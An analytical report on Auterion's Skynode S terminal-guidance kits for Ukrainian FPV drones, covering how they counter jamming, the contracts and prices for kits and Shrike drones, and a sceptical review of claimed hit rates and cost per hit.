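# Auterion's Skynode S terminal-guidance kits in Ukraine

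## What the Skynode S kit is and what it does

The US-German company Auterion makes Skynode S, a palm-sized flight computer for small drones. Ukrainian forces use it on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are cheap and carry an explosive charge. The pilot watches live video from an onboard camera and usually steers the drone into the target. With Skynode S, the pilot marks the target in the video and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, even if Russian jamming has cut its radio link. This is called terminal guidance. Auterion's kits were in combat in Ukraine by mid-2024, and the company has since gone from shipping thousands to shipping tens of thousands. Most public information about the kits comes from Auterion.

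### Why jamming stops an ordinary FPV drone

An FPV pilot depends on two radio signals, one that carries commands to the drone and one that carries video back. The video is a particular weak point because nearly all FPV pilots steer by it, as Schwennesen points out in *Eyewitness to war*, and technicians on both sides work hard to disrupt it.

Jamming drowns a signal in noise, and whether it succeeds depends largely on distance. The pilot may be many kilometres away, while the jammer is often mounted on the vehicle under attack. As the drone approaches, the pilot's signal gets weaker and the jammer's gets stronger, so the jammer needs less power to break the control link. UNDEF's *Skynode S*, an Argentine defence university's reprint of a June 2024 article from the trade outlet Breaking Defense, explains that the pilot loses control just when steering must be most exact, because a small drone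 carries a small charge and even a slight error can mean a miss.

Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, described the same thing to Magill (2024), in *Auterion’s Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming*. He said that jammers in Ukraine are local, fitted to "every trench, every tank, every vehicle", and that a pilot will lose the picture as the drone closes in on a tank. Meier has a product to sell, but independent accounts describe the same problem. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in 12 to 18 seconds. Larger Russian systems jam much wider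 areas, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes hit Ukrainian drones by mistake.

Hills, buildings and trees can cut the link even without a jammer, because they block radio waves. A drone is more likely to drop behind them as it descends towards its target.

The number of drones lost to jamming is uncertain. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a Forbes report, said that jamming brings down at least half of FPVs before they reach the target. Macaulay (2026), in *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot*, put losses of manually flown FPVs at about nine in ten where jamming is heaviest, but gave no source. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, described six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas and listed susceptibility to jamming among the weapon's main faults.

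### The company and the kit

Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in Zurich in 2017 to build a business on PX4, open-source autopilot software that keeps an aircraft stable and on course. PX4 grew out of Meier's academic work at ETH Zurich. He also created the Pixhawk autopilot hardware and MAVLink, a protocol drones use to exchange data with ground stations. Drone makers use all three widely in civil and military aircraft. The company now works from Arlington, Virginia, and Munich. The defence publisher Janes calls it Swiss-US in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) and US-German in a report on another of its ventures (Janes, 2026).

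Auterion launched Skynode S in June 2024 with separate announcements for commercial and military buyers. The commercial announcement (Auterion, 2024) describes a single board that combines a flight controller, which runs the motors and keeps the drone steady, with a second computer for more demanding tasks such as processing camera images. The second computer has a neural processing unit, a circuit designed to run neural networks quickly. Putting both computers on one thin, light board matters on an FPV drone because heavier electronics reduce its range or the amount of explosive it can carry.

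The board alone is not a weapon, and civilian customers can use it for mapping or inspecting infrastructure. The strike kit adds a camera, a radio module and Auterion's software, according to *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*, an article in the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi that relied on a Financial Times interview with Meier. The targeting software was called Track and Intercept at launch, but more recent company material calls it Strike. According to Defense Advancement's *Three New Unmanned Systems Products Announced to Support Modern Warfighters*, Auterion's government arm released the software together with Skynode S and Dragon, a reference design for a complete low-cost attack drone.

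The targeting software runs on AuterionOS, the company's operating system for drones, which builds on PX4 and MAVLink, according to Auterion's current product page, *Skynode S*. Meier often compares it to Android because many manufacturers can build the aircraft, and apps from Auterion or other firms run on all of them. The kit can therefore go onto drones that Auterion did not design. The main example in Ukraine is the Shrike, an FPV drone from the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the two companies now plan to build Shrikes together in a German factory. Each drone will combine a SkyFall airframe with Auterion's electronics and operating system, according to InternetUA's *Компанії SkyFall та Auterion домовилися про спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині* (2026).

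It is harder to judge how easily the kit can be adapted to different types of drone. Auterion advertises "easy integration or retrofit" in a 2025 brochure but doesn't say how long the work takes. CSIS found that a comparable Ukrainian product, the ZIR kit, needed manual adjustment for each new type of drone, which took from several weeks to a month. Auterion's kit may take less time.

Auterion's description of what the board can do has also changed. In its military announcement, Auterion (2024) called Skynode S the first product of its kind to offer swarm control, in which software coordinates several drones under one operator. When the Shrike deliveries began two years later, the drones shipped with terminal guidance but not swarming, which Auterion (2026) said a future software update would add.

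### A strike as the operator sees it

The mission begins like any other FPV flight. The operator flies the drone towards the target area over the radio link and watches the video. When a target comes into view, the operator taps it on the screen, and the software begins to track it in the video, a function called target lock or pixel lock.

According to *Strike UI*, part of Auterion's user documentation, the operator marks a target with one command and orders the strike with another. On the second command, the onboard computer takes over the steering and flies the drone into the marked object, correcting course if the object moves. Rozouvan describes the same sequence for the Shrike, in which the operator designates a target and the drone locks on, then flies itself in with no manual piloting. Meier says a human still chooses the target.

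According to the documentation, the operator can also call off a strike that has begun. But the abort command has to reach the drone, so the operator presumably cannot stop the strike once jamming has cut the link.

| Stage | Who steers | Is the radio link needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying to the target area | Operator | Yes, in ordinary use |
| Finding the target in the video | Operator | Yes |
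| Marking it and ordering the strike | Operator, until the handover | Yes |
| Final approach | Drone | No |
| Calling off the strike | Operator intervenes | Yes |

Auterion's claims about jamming apply only to the final approach. In 2024 the company stated this limit accurately, advertising software immune to jamming "during terminal approach phase". When it announced the Pentagon contract a year later, it said more loosely that drones with the kit become resistant to jamming "once activated", which a reader could easily take to mean the whole flight (Auterion, 2025).

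Other guidance kits in Ukraine work similarly. CSIS describes the VGI-9, which drone makers named as one of the most widely used. The pilot flies the drone to the area, confirms the target by eye and switches on the lock, after which the drone needs no further input. If the link survives, the pilot can still steer the drone towards a better point of impact. According to the newsletter Trench Art, FPV drones began using such guidance on a large scale in 2025. Skynode S therefore has many competitors, and some of what researchers have learned about them probably applies to it too.

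Auterion has given two figures for how far from the target the handover can take place. In July 2025 it claimed that drones with the kit can track and engage moving targets from up to one kilometre away, but in its brochure from the same summer it offered engagement "from over 1000m". The first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum, and neither comes with test conditions. Militarnyi repeats the one-kilometre figure, but its account is based on the interview with Meier and so does not independently confirm it. No outside tester appears to have published a measurement for Skynode S.

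The claim is still plausible. CSIS reports that, across the Ukrainian systems it studied, the distance at which drones can recognise and lock on to a target grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to as much as two kilometres in the best conditions.

The longer lock-on distance matters because of jammers. A drone that can lock on only at 300 metres may already be inside the jammed zone around a protected vehicle, and its operator may have no picture left in which to mark the target. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away, at 60 kilometres an hour, flies on its own for about a minute and spends at least the first 40 seconds outside the zone. The operator has time to mark the target, check the lock and give the order before the video cuts out. However, the target is smaller in the picture when the operator marks it from farther away, and the software has to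 track it for longer.

### What the kit leaves unsolved

The drone still has to get close enough for a target to appear on the operator's video feed. Wide-area jamming or a hill can cut the link long before then. Meier told Breaking Defense, in the article that UNDEF reprinted, that the same board can work with add-ons for navigating without GPS, including jamming-resistant antennas and software that compares the ground below with satellite maps. These would help the drone determine its position but would not restore the video the operator needs to mark a target.

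Terminal guidance can therefore rescue only attacks in which the drone has already reached its target area and locked on. The loss figures for ordinary FPVs do not separate drones that lost their link on the way from those that lost it in the last few hundred metres, so they cannot show what share of the losses terminal guidance could prevent.

Terminal guidance begins only after the operator has picked out a target. The kit does not make a vehicle under netting or in a tree line any easier to see on the operator's screen.

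Then the software has to keep the target in view, which is difficult when an object turns, passes behind cover or sits in poor light. Meier said in 2024 that his engineers had built a tracker that could cope with these conditions, after six intense months with setbacks. Euromaidan Press, citing the Forbes report, quotes the commander of the Ukrainian National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, under the name Michael, as calling the results of a couple of tests of AI-guided drones "quite inconclusive". He said the drone could lock on, but only if the target stood out sharply from its background. He did not say whose product he had tested, and a couple of tests is little evidence, but all camera-based systems have difficulty with targets that blend into their background.

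CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that weaken ordinary optical and infrared sensors. Auterion says its software also works with infrared cameras, which should help at night. Jajcay wrote that fog grounds FPV drones completely. Trench Art (2025) calls that an overstatement. It agrees that fog can effectively blind an FPV, but argues that newer algorithms can work in such conditions. It is unclear whether this is true of Skynode S.

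Ukrainian operators told CSIS that they expect current guidance systems to hit within a "reasonable impact radius". A drone locked onto a tank will probably hit it, but not necessarily on the thin armour that a skilled pilot with a clear picture would have aimed for.

### Fibre-optic drones

Drones can also avoid jamming by doing without radio. A fibre-optic FPV drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable as it flies and sends video and receives commands through it, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on interviews with 38 practitioners and specialists, dates the first documented Russian use to March 2024 and says that Ukrainian forces had copied it within a week. By January 2026 typical ranges had reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports gave ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres for some drones.

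Unlike Skynode S, the cable protects the whole flight, including the journey out and the search for a target. The pilot also keeps a clear picture until impact. Cable-guided drones can fly down stairwells and into basements where a radio signal would be lost. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, likewise notes that these drones keep their signal behind obstacles that block ordinary radio control.

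The cable has its own drawbacks. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre can tangle or break. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled that drones in the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region had to fly much more slowly to keep their cables clear of the trees. Macaulay adds that the enemy can follow a cable back to the pilot.

Every fibre-optic drone also needs a trained pilot from launch to impact, and trained pilots are scarce. Ukraine's defence ministry counted just over 5,000 drone operators trained in 2025, Macaulay reports, of whom 437 earned the highest qualification, while the country was aiming to build about 19,000 FPVs a day. A kit like Auterion's has the advantage here because it takes over the part of the flight that demands the most skill. Auterion claims in its brochure that training drops from weeks to hours. That is a sales claim, but CSIS heard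 much the same about guidance systems in general, with soldiers learning to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

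## The deliveries and who paid for them

Auterion says it has delivered three batches of Skynode S to Ukraine. Neither the Pentagon nor the Ukrainian government appears to have publicly confirmed any of the deliveries, at least in English.

| Batch | Who paid | Price | Delivery, according to Auterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Thousands" of kits, from 2024 | Not public | Discounted, amount unknown | Shipped by July 2025 |
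| 33,000 kits, announced July 2025 | The Pentagon | About $50 million | Complete by July 2026 |
| 50,000 Shrike drones with the kit, announced July 2026 | "A European NATO nation", reportedly Germany | About €90 million | Complete by November 2026 |

### The first shipments

Ukrainian forces were already using Skynode S in combat when Auterion presented it in 2024, according to the company. The board's list price was a mid-three-digit sum in dollars, so probably around $500, and Auterion offered it in Ukraine at a special "Ukraine Aid" price, according to The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*. The size of the discount and the names of the customers are not public. The customers could have been drone manufacturers, the army, or the volunteer groups that buy equipment for Ukrainian units.

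Some of these boards may have gone onto aircraft other than FPVs, but Meier has not published a breakdown. He said at the time that tests on larger Ukrainian drones, similar to the Russian Lancet and the Iranian Shahed, had gone well and that the system would reach the front within weeks.

The only figure for this first period is Meier's later "thousands", but his other remarks narrow it down. In July 2025 he said that the new order for 33,000 kits increased the company's support for Ukraine "more than tenfold". If the new order was more than ten times everything before it, Auterion had shipped fewer than about 3,300 kits in its first year or so. Euromaidan Press' *FT*, a summary of Meier's interview with the Financial Times, reports that he also called the new commitment "10 times in scale", which gives about the same number. At list price, 3,300 boards would have cost less than $2 million,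 compared with about $50 million for the next order.

### The Pentagon's 33,000 kits

The Financial Times published its interview on 27 July 2025, and Auterion put out a press release the next day. Nearly all public knowledge of the contract comes from these two texts, and Meier was the main source for both.

The United States paid for the kits as part of its security assistance to Ukraine, under a contract worth nearly $50 million, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI drone kits under US defense deal*, which also draws on the interview. Meier distinguished the order from a "mega-deal" on joint drone production that President Zelensky was then discussing with President Trump. The two were easy to confuse because Auterion's release credited the company with "a pioneering role in U.S.-Ukrainian co-production".

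The $50 million contract for 33,000 kits works out to about $1,500 per kit, roughly three times the 2024 list price of the board. But a strike kit includes more than the board, and the contract, whose exact contents are not public, may also have paid for training, spare parts, support or transport. Neither Auterion nor the press coverage appears to name the Pentagon office that signed the contract or the aid programme that funded it, which makes the order hard to trace in official records.

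The price did not include drones, which Ukraine had to provide. Meier presented this as a strength, telling the Financial Times that Ukraine had "a fantastic drone industry" and that Auterion wanted to add things the country did not already have. Ukraine already had terminal guidance, however. In their Reuters report on the order, Hunder and Balmforth wrote that a Ukrainian official had spoken the year before of dozens of AI-augmented guidance systems. The Pentagon contract mainly added a large supply of one such system at American expense.

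The Financial Times reported that Ukraine would receive the 33,000 kits by the end of 2025, but Auterion said in its release only that shipments would "commence within 2025". Auterion could have met that timetable while delivering most of the kits after 2025.

On 23 September 2025, while announcing that it had raised $130 million, Auterion (2025) said that it "is delivering tens of thousands" of strike kits to Ukrainian forces under the contract. The present tense suggests that shipping had started, although companies sometimes use it for work they have only agreed to do. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital backed $25 million of the funding round without diluting existing shareholders. That money financed the company and was separate from the payment for the kits.

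According to Meier's newsletter post *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry*, all the kits had arrived by 13 July 2026. He did not say when the last ones were delivered. He lists the kits among the company's achievements of the previous 12 months, which would fit delivery by the end of 2025. But he also counts them towards the 100,000 drones that Auterion would help deliver "this year", which is literally true only if the kits arrived in 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the company met the date that the Financial Times reported.

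After a kit arrives, someone still has to mount it on a drone and get that drone to a unit that will fly it. Meier's figure covers kits that reached Ukraine, and he did not say how many had flown.

### The 50,000 Shrikes

The order that Auterion and SkyFall announced on 13 July 2026 was for complete Shrike drones, so nobody in Ukraine has to find an aircraft for each kit. Auterion holds the contract and carries it out with SkyFall. Rozouvan reported that workers in Germany fit Skynode S to the drones.

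Meier put the contract at about €90 million ($102 million). This comes to €1,800 (roughly $2,050) per drone, including ground control stations and programme overhead but not the warhead. *Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with precision guidance tech* (Sawers, 2026) repeats these figures from Meier's post, so Meier is the only source for them.

A year after the Pentagon paid about $1,500 per kit, a European government paid only about $550 more for a kit, a drone to carry it and a share of the ground equipment. It is more likely that the kit had become cheaper, or that the Pentagon's money had bought more than kits, than that $550 covered the drone and ground equipment. Meier says an order of this size lets Auterion negotiate better prices for Skynode S parts, which supports the first explanation. Meier also puts the cheapest manually flown Ukrainian models at around $400 without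 a warhead, so $550 could have been enough, but it would have left little for the ground stations and overhead. Nobody has published the price of a Shrike without the kit.

His comparison with Western weapons is less precise. He wrote that Western armies have been buying precision munitions at "six or seven figures per shot", and that these cost 30 to 60 times as much as a Shrike. At $2,050 per Shrike, that is about $62,000 to $123,000, and only the top of that range reaches six figures. The drone is still far cheaper than such a munition, but a buyer would need to know the cost of each successful strike, which depends on how often the drones hit.

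### Who paid for the Shrikes

Auterion has described the customer only as "a European NATO nation", and Meier wrote that he could not comment on which one. Two reporters identified it as Germany. Rozouvan, in Janes, cited a defence source, and Sawers, in the trade publication Resilience Media, cited unnamed sources of his own. Both articles appeared around the time of the announcement, and the reporters may have spoken to the same people.

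Meier credited the company's Munich team with delivering the order, which Sawers also took as a hint. This is weak evidence, because Munich is Auterion's European headquarters and would probably have handled the work for any European customer. Auterion had also been seeking business with Berlin, which is stronger evidence. In July 2025 The Kyiv Independent reported that the company expected to conclude further software agreements with European countries, such as Germany.

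Germany is therefore the likely payer, but the German government does not appear to have confirmed it. Meier wrote that some categories of weapons for Ukraine "remain politically contested" in Berlin, which might explain the secrecy. But Auterion and its Ukrainian partner Airlogix have openly named the German government as the customer for a separate order of more than 5,000 long-range drones, according to *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026).

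### Delivery and the planned factory

The Shrikes seem to have arrived quickly. Auterion said on 13 July that deliveries had begun that week and would finish "over the coming months". Meier said production was nearly complete and the main task left was shipping. By late November, he said SkyFall and Auterion had delivered more than 50,000 drones with terminal guidance to Ukrainian units. InternetUA published his statement on 24 November, citing the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform.

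If all of those drones belonged to the July order, the companies handed over about 375 a day for 19 weeks. That rate is believable for drones that had mostly been built before the first shipment. It is unclear from Meier's wording whether the total also includes Shrikes the companies supplied under other arrangements. Ukrinform attributed its report to Auterion, so the report is not independent confirmation.

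Meier made the statement while announcing SkyFall x Auterion, the joint venture behind the planned German factory. So far the two companies have agreed only that they intend to form the venture. Singsit reports that they want to manufacture at high volume, but they do not seem to have published an opening date, an output target or a price.

The venture is part of Build with Ukraine, a German-Ukrainian defence cooperation programme, and both governments support it. This time the company has said who will finance production, naming the German side. The factory would start with Shrikes and later add SkyFall's interceptor drones and aircraft for medium-range and long-range strikes. Its first customer would be the Ukrainian military, with the German armed forces as a possible second. For Ukraine the main attraction is safety, since a plant in Germany, unlike one in Ukraine, is not exposed to Russian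 air strikes. Germany would gain jobs and its own source of a drone that Ukrainian units already use.

### How large the deliveries are

These orders are large by Western standards. Meier compared the Shrike contract with the first purchase under Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme to buy cheap attack drones in bulk. That purchase covered 30,000 drones from 11 manufacturers, and Sawers puts its value at $150 million, an average of $5,000 per drone. The Shrike order was for 20,000 more drones than that and cost about a third less.

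According to Hunder and Balmforth, Ukraine's government said it would buy 4.5 million small FPV drones during 2025. The Pentagon's 33,000 kits would have equipped about 0.7 per cent of them. Ukraine aimed to build about 19,000 FPVs a day in 2026. At that rate, its factories would build enough drones to use all 33,000 kits in less than two days and would match the whole Shrike order in less than three.

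Both Ukrainian figures are plans, so actual purchases and production may have been lower. Even if Ukraine had bought only half of the 4.5 million, there would have been enough kits for about 1.5 per cent of those bought.

In July 2026 Meier wrote that Auterion would help deliver 100,000 drones to Ukraine that year, with money from several Western governments. Two weeks later he put the year's total at more than 100,000 systems (Biggs 2026, *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*). The 33,000 kits, the 50,000 Shrikes and the 5,000 or so Airlogix drones add up to about 88,000, which leaves some 12,000 that Meier has not described. It is unclear whether these include drones for Artemis, a separate Pentagon project for long-range attack drones. Auterion is one of its four contractors, according to DIU's *Four companies selected to provide long range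 one way unmanned platforms*.

The total also mixes orders with deliveries. Auterion and Airlogix do not expect to finish their German order until the middle of 2027, so some of the 100,000 cannot have reached Ukraine in 2026. Meier's heading for part of the post, "We have 100,000 drones on contract", is more accurate than his statement about deliveries. If all 100,000 were FPVs and arrived within a year, they would equal a little over five days of Ukraine's target production.

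Auterion's share of the drones that have terminal guidance must be larger than its share of all FPVs, because most FPVs have had no guidance. The size of the difference is unknown, because there seems to be no public count of the guided drones Ukrainian forces receive.

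## Does the kit make drones hit more often?

Terminal guidance probably raises hit rates where jamming is heavy, but nobody outside Auterion has published a hit rate for Skynode S. The company's figures date from 2024. No Ukrainian unit appears to have reported results for the product by name, so the other evidence concerns rival systems or guidance systems in general.

### Auterion's figures

When Auterion launched the board in June 2024, Meier said that drones carrying it had hit their targets 100 per cent of the time in their first deployments in Ukraine. The Decoder reported that he compared this with 20 to 40 per cent for manually flown drones that lost their link to jamming. He expected the rate to fall but to stay well above the rate for manual flight. He does not seem to have said how many flights the figure covered. A short perfect run is weak evidence, because drones that hit 90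 per cent of the time will hit ten targets out of ten about a third of the time.

The launch release exists in two versions, both dated 27 June 2024. In one, Auterion (2024) claimed that Skynode S raised success rates "from 20% to over 90%" and called the software immune to jamming. In the other, which the company's website lists as posted on 28 June, Auterion gave no figure and claimed immunity only during the final approach. The trade press used both versions. *Auterion Unveils Drone Tech That Can Bypass Enemy Jamming*, an article in The Defense Post (2024), gave the success rate as "up to 90 percent", although Auterion had claimed more than 90%. Defense Advancement used the version without a figure.

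Both versions mention hundreds of test flights and successful front-line strikes by Ukrainian customers but give no results for either. That September, Meier told Magill that the technology was "combat-proven" but said he could not give precise details of its use in the war.

Two years later, when Auterion announced the 50,000 Shrikes, it promised precision against moving and evasive targets but gave no hit rate. It cited hits on a Mi-8 helicopter and a TOS-1A heavy flamethrower system as part of the Shrike's combat record, but did not say that Skynode S had guided any of the strikes.

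### The 70 to 80 per cent estimate

The most widely quoted figures for guidance systems in general come from Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the 2025 CSIS study. She reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. She based the figures on interviews and wrote that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct, but she published no flight counts and did not define a success.

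The agreement among several organisations is some evidence for the figure, especially as some of the interviewees had nothing to sell, but they may have been repeating a number already in circulation. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that AI-operated FPVs could reach hit rates of around 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Nover, writing for GZERO Media, identified him as Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian technology accelerator. Makarchuk was making a forecast, but by early 2025 developers were claiming the same 80 per cent as a result they had already achieved, although guided drones were still rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

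Bondar's other figures add little independent support. She wrote that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true if the success rate without guidance is 20 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, reaching the same final rate would take a seven- or eightfold increase. She also wrote that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. A drone that hits about 12 per cent of the time needs eight or nine attempts on average, so this may be the same estimate expressed as a number of drones.

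Later writers have sometimes treated the estimate as firmer than it is. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, called 70 to 80 per cent "conservative" and multiplied it by the Pentagon's 33,000 kits to predict that they would intercept 23,000 to 26,000 enemy drones, although Auterion sells the strike kit for attacks on ground targets.

There is still good reason to expect some improvement, even without jamming. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that the video can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a place the truck has already left. A computer on the drone gets the camera's images directly, without the radio link's delay.

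### Doubts from the front

The best-known sceptic is Michael, the National Guard commander whose tests of target lock were inconclusive. His comments were not about Skynode S. They appeared in a Forbes report that Euromaidan Press summarised on 6 March 2025.

Michael also disputed the developers' 80 per cent figure. He said a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could do as well, and that finding targets was especially difficult in summer. But he thought target lock was useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone and has an interest in promoting the technology, admitted in the same report that machine vision was not developing as fast as his industry had expected.

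Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, still found that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale. By that autumn, target lock was "fairly standard issue" on Ukrainian FPV drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Axe (2026) argued in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that wide adoption had largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay had encountered as a volunteer.

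Axe is probably right that Michael's verdict is out of date as a description of the technology. But we can't infer the hit rate from wide adoption, and "largely solved" seems too strong. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable, now make up 70 per cent of those used by the National Guard, Michael's own force, up from about a fifth. Target lock may work well on the Guard's remaining drones, but the Guard evidently did not consider it enough to overcome jamming.

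Soldiers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 are mixed:

- A pilot in the 58th Brigade, call sign Mex, described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said his crew "simply could not hit it" without the guidance system, which he did not name. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, added that people in the industry say the software often needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.
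- One unit hit with all of its first ten launches using TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The Nemesis brigade succeeded with roughly half of its first 20. Both results come from Le Monde by way of Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.
- Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant whose unit flies drones from the German company Helsing near Pokrovsk, said the older HF-1 model had hit more than 50 per cent of targets there after a poor start. The newer HX-2 had trouble with launching and with cloudy weather when a reporter visited, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

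The two TFL-1 results, one perfect and one mediocre, are the most useful here because both units used the same product. If the module had been equally likely to hit in both units, luck would produce a gap that wide only about one time in a hundred, so the crews, the conditions or the way of counting probably differed. Meier's 100 per cent also came from first deployments.

### Which drones are counted

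Jajcay kept statistics on his team's manually flown drones in 2024 and 2025, and the hit rate varies widely depending on what one counts.

| What counts as an attempt and a hit | Hit rate |
| --- | --- |
| All requested missions, including those the team declined; the charge must explode | 20–30% |
| All drones launched; the charge must explode | 43% |
| All drones launched; reaching and striking the target is enough | About 53% |

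The last figure also includes the roughly 10 per cent of sorties in which the drone struck its target but the warhead failed to detonate. A developer could accurately describe the same team as succeeding either a quarter or half of the time.

Jajcay's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much terminal guidance could have helped his team. The team lost 31 per cent of its sorties to enemy jamming, about 3 per cent to unannounced Ukrainian jamming, and at least another 3 per cent to interference from other drones. If guidance had turned all of those losses into hits, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to 80 per cent. That matches the top of Bondar's range, but it assumes that every drone had found its target and locked on before losing its link, and that none then missed. If half of the losses had become hits, the rate would have been a little over 60 per cent. Guidance might also have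 prevented some ordinary pilot errors, but it would not have fixed the faulty warheads.

Meier has not said whether his 100 per cent hit rate covers all the drones launched or only those that locked on. If half the drones locked on and all of those hit, the rate would be 100 per cent of the drones that locked on but 50 per cent of those launched. Karpyuk's figure is also ambiguous, because he gave the share of targets hit, and a crew may send several drones at one target.

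Results are also hard to observe. Guidance matters most when the pilot has lost the video and so cannot see what the drone hit. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of targeting software, told Reuters in 2024 that heavy jamming around valuable targets often made visual confirmation impossible. His company had delivered more than 10,000 units by then. He said that three tanks had definitely been destroyed and that there had been many strikes on logistics targets. A second drone can film the result, as one did when Karpyuk's unit hit a truck with an HX-2, but one isn't always available. Counting every unseen strike as a miss will understate a unit's hit rate, but leaving those strikes out may overstate it.

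### Jamming, pilots and targets

Much of the disagreement between Bondar's interviewees and Michael depends on which pilots they use for comparison. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPVs succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. If guidance brings everyone to 70 or 80 per cent, an ordinary crew would hit about five or more times as often, a pilot who already hits half the time would hit 40 to 60 per cent more often, and Michael's skilled pilot, who hits 80 per cent of the time unaided, would gain nothing.

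His estimate is well above what CSIS heard about skilled pilots. He may have meant drones with a clear radio link, which would explain the gap. The Reuters official said that most FPV units' hit rate had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent by mid-2024, mainly because of jamming, and to as little as 10 per cent for new pilots. Macaulay put losses at about nine in ten in the heaviest jamming. Even an excellent pilot could hardly exceed a 10 per cent hit rate there, and a working target lock could make a very large difference. In a sector with little jamming, it would mostly help beginners. United24 Media, citing Forces News, reported in 2026 that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. That fits this pattern, but the figure may come from Bondar's estimate.

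The choice of target also affects the hit rate. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck, and a disabled vehicle is easier to hit than one driving away. An engineer quoted by Velhan said that reliably recognising soldiers on foot was extremely difficult without advanced optics. Summer makes this harder, presumably because leaves hide people and vehicles.

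Newer software may track targets more reliably. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his system could recognise a vehicle as it passed through shadows or along a treeline, where older trackers lose it. He cited preliminary results from one brigade whose hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent. He sells the product, and Bondar told the same newspaper she suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. She told Breaking Defense (2025) that the type of drone and the camera affect which images are suitable for training an algorithm. Good results on one drone may therefore not carry over to another.

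Even a hit does not always stop the target. In April 2025, according to DroneXL's summary of a New York Times investigation, a Bumblebee drone struck a Russian armoured vehicle, which kept moving until a second Bumblebee immobilised it. The Bumblebee is a guided drone from a venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The manufacturer's claim of a direct-hit rate above 70 per cent comes from a sales pamphlet.

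To separate the kit's effect from these other influences, a tester would have to give the same crews both guided and unguided drones, in the same sector over the same weeks, and count every launch. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for Skynode S or any of its rivals in Ukraine.

### What a hit costs

Even a large improvement in hit rate may not save money if the guidance is expensive. The illustrative example below assumes $500 for an ordinary FPV, which is what Jajcay's team spent on materiel per sortie, and $1,515 for the kit, the average price under the Pentagon contract.

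An unguided drone that hits 20 per cent of the time needs five attempts per hit on average, so each hit costs $2,500. With the kit, each attempt costs $2,015, so the guided drone has to hit about 81 per cent of the time to match that cost per hit. If jamming has cut the unguided rate to 10 per cent, each unguided hit costs $5,000 and the kit breaks even at about 40 per cent.

In both cases the kit makes an attempt about four times as expensive, so to break even it has to make a hit about four times as likely. A unit that already hits more than a quarter of the time could not break even at this price, because its guided drones would need a hit rate above 100 per cent. The drones in the Shrike order, at about $2,050 each, would need to hit 82 per cent of the time to match the cost per hit of a $500 drone that hits 20 per cent of the time.

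The result depends heavily on the price of the guidance:

| Cost added to a $500 drone | Break-even if unguided drones hit 10% | If they hit 20% | If they hit 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,515 (Pentagon contract average) | 40% | 81% | Impossible |
| $500 (roughly the 2024 list price of the Skynode S board alone) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| $100 (upper price of a TFL-1 module) | 12% | 24% | 36% |

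A TFL-1 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20 to 24 per cent. Units would therefore have good reason to buy cheap guidance even if the benefit were small, so its popularity in Ukraine does not confirm the dramatic figures. The Pentagon kits are even weaker evidence of what Ukrainian units think the guidance is worth, because Washington paid for them.

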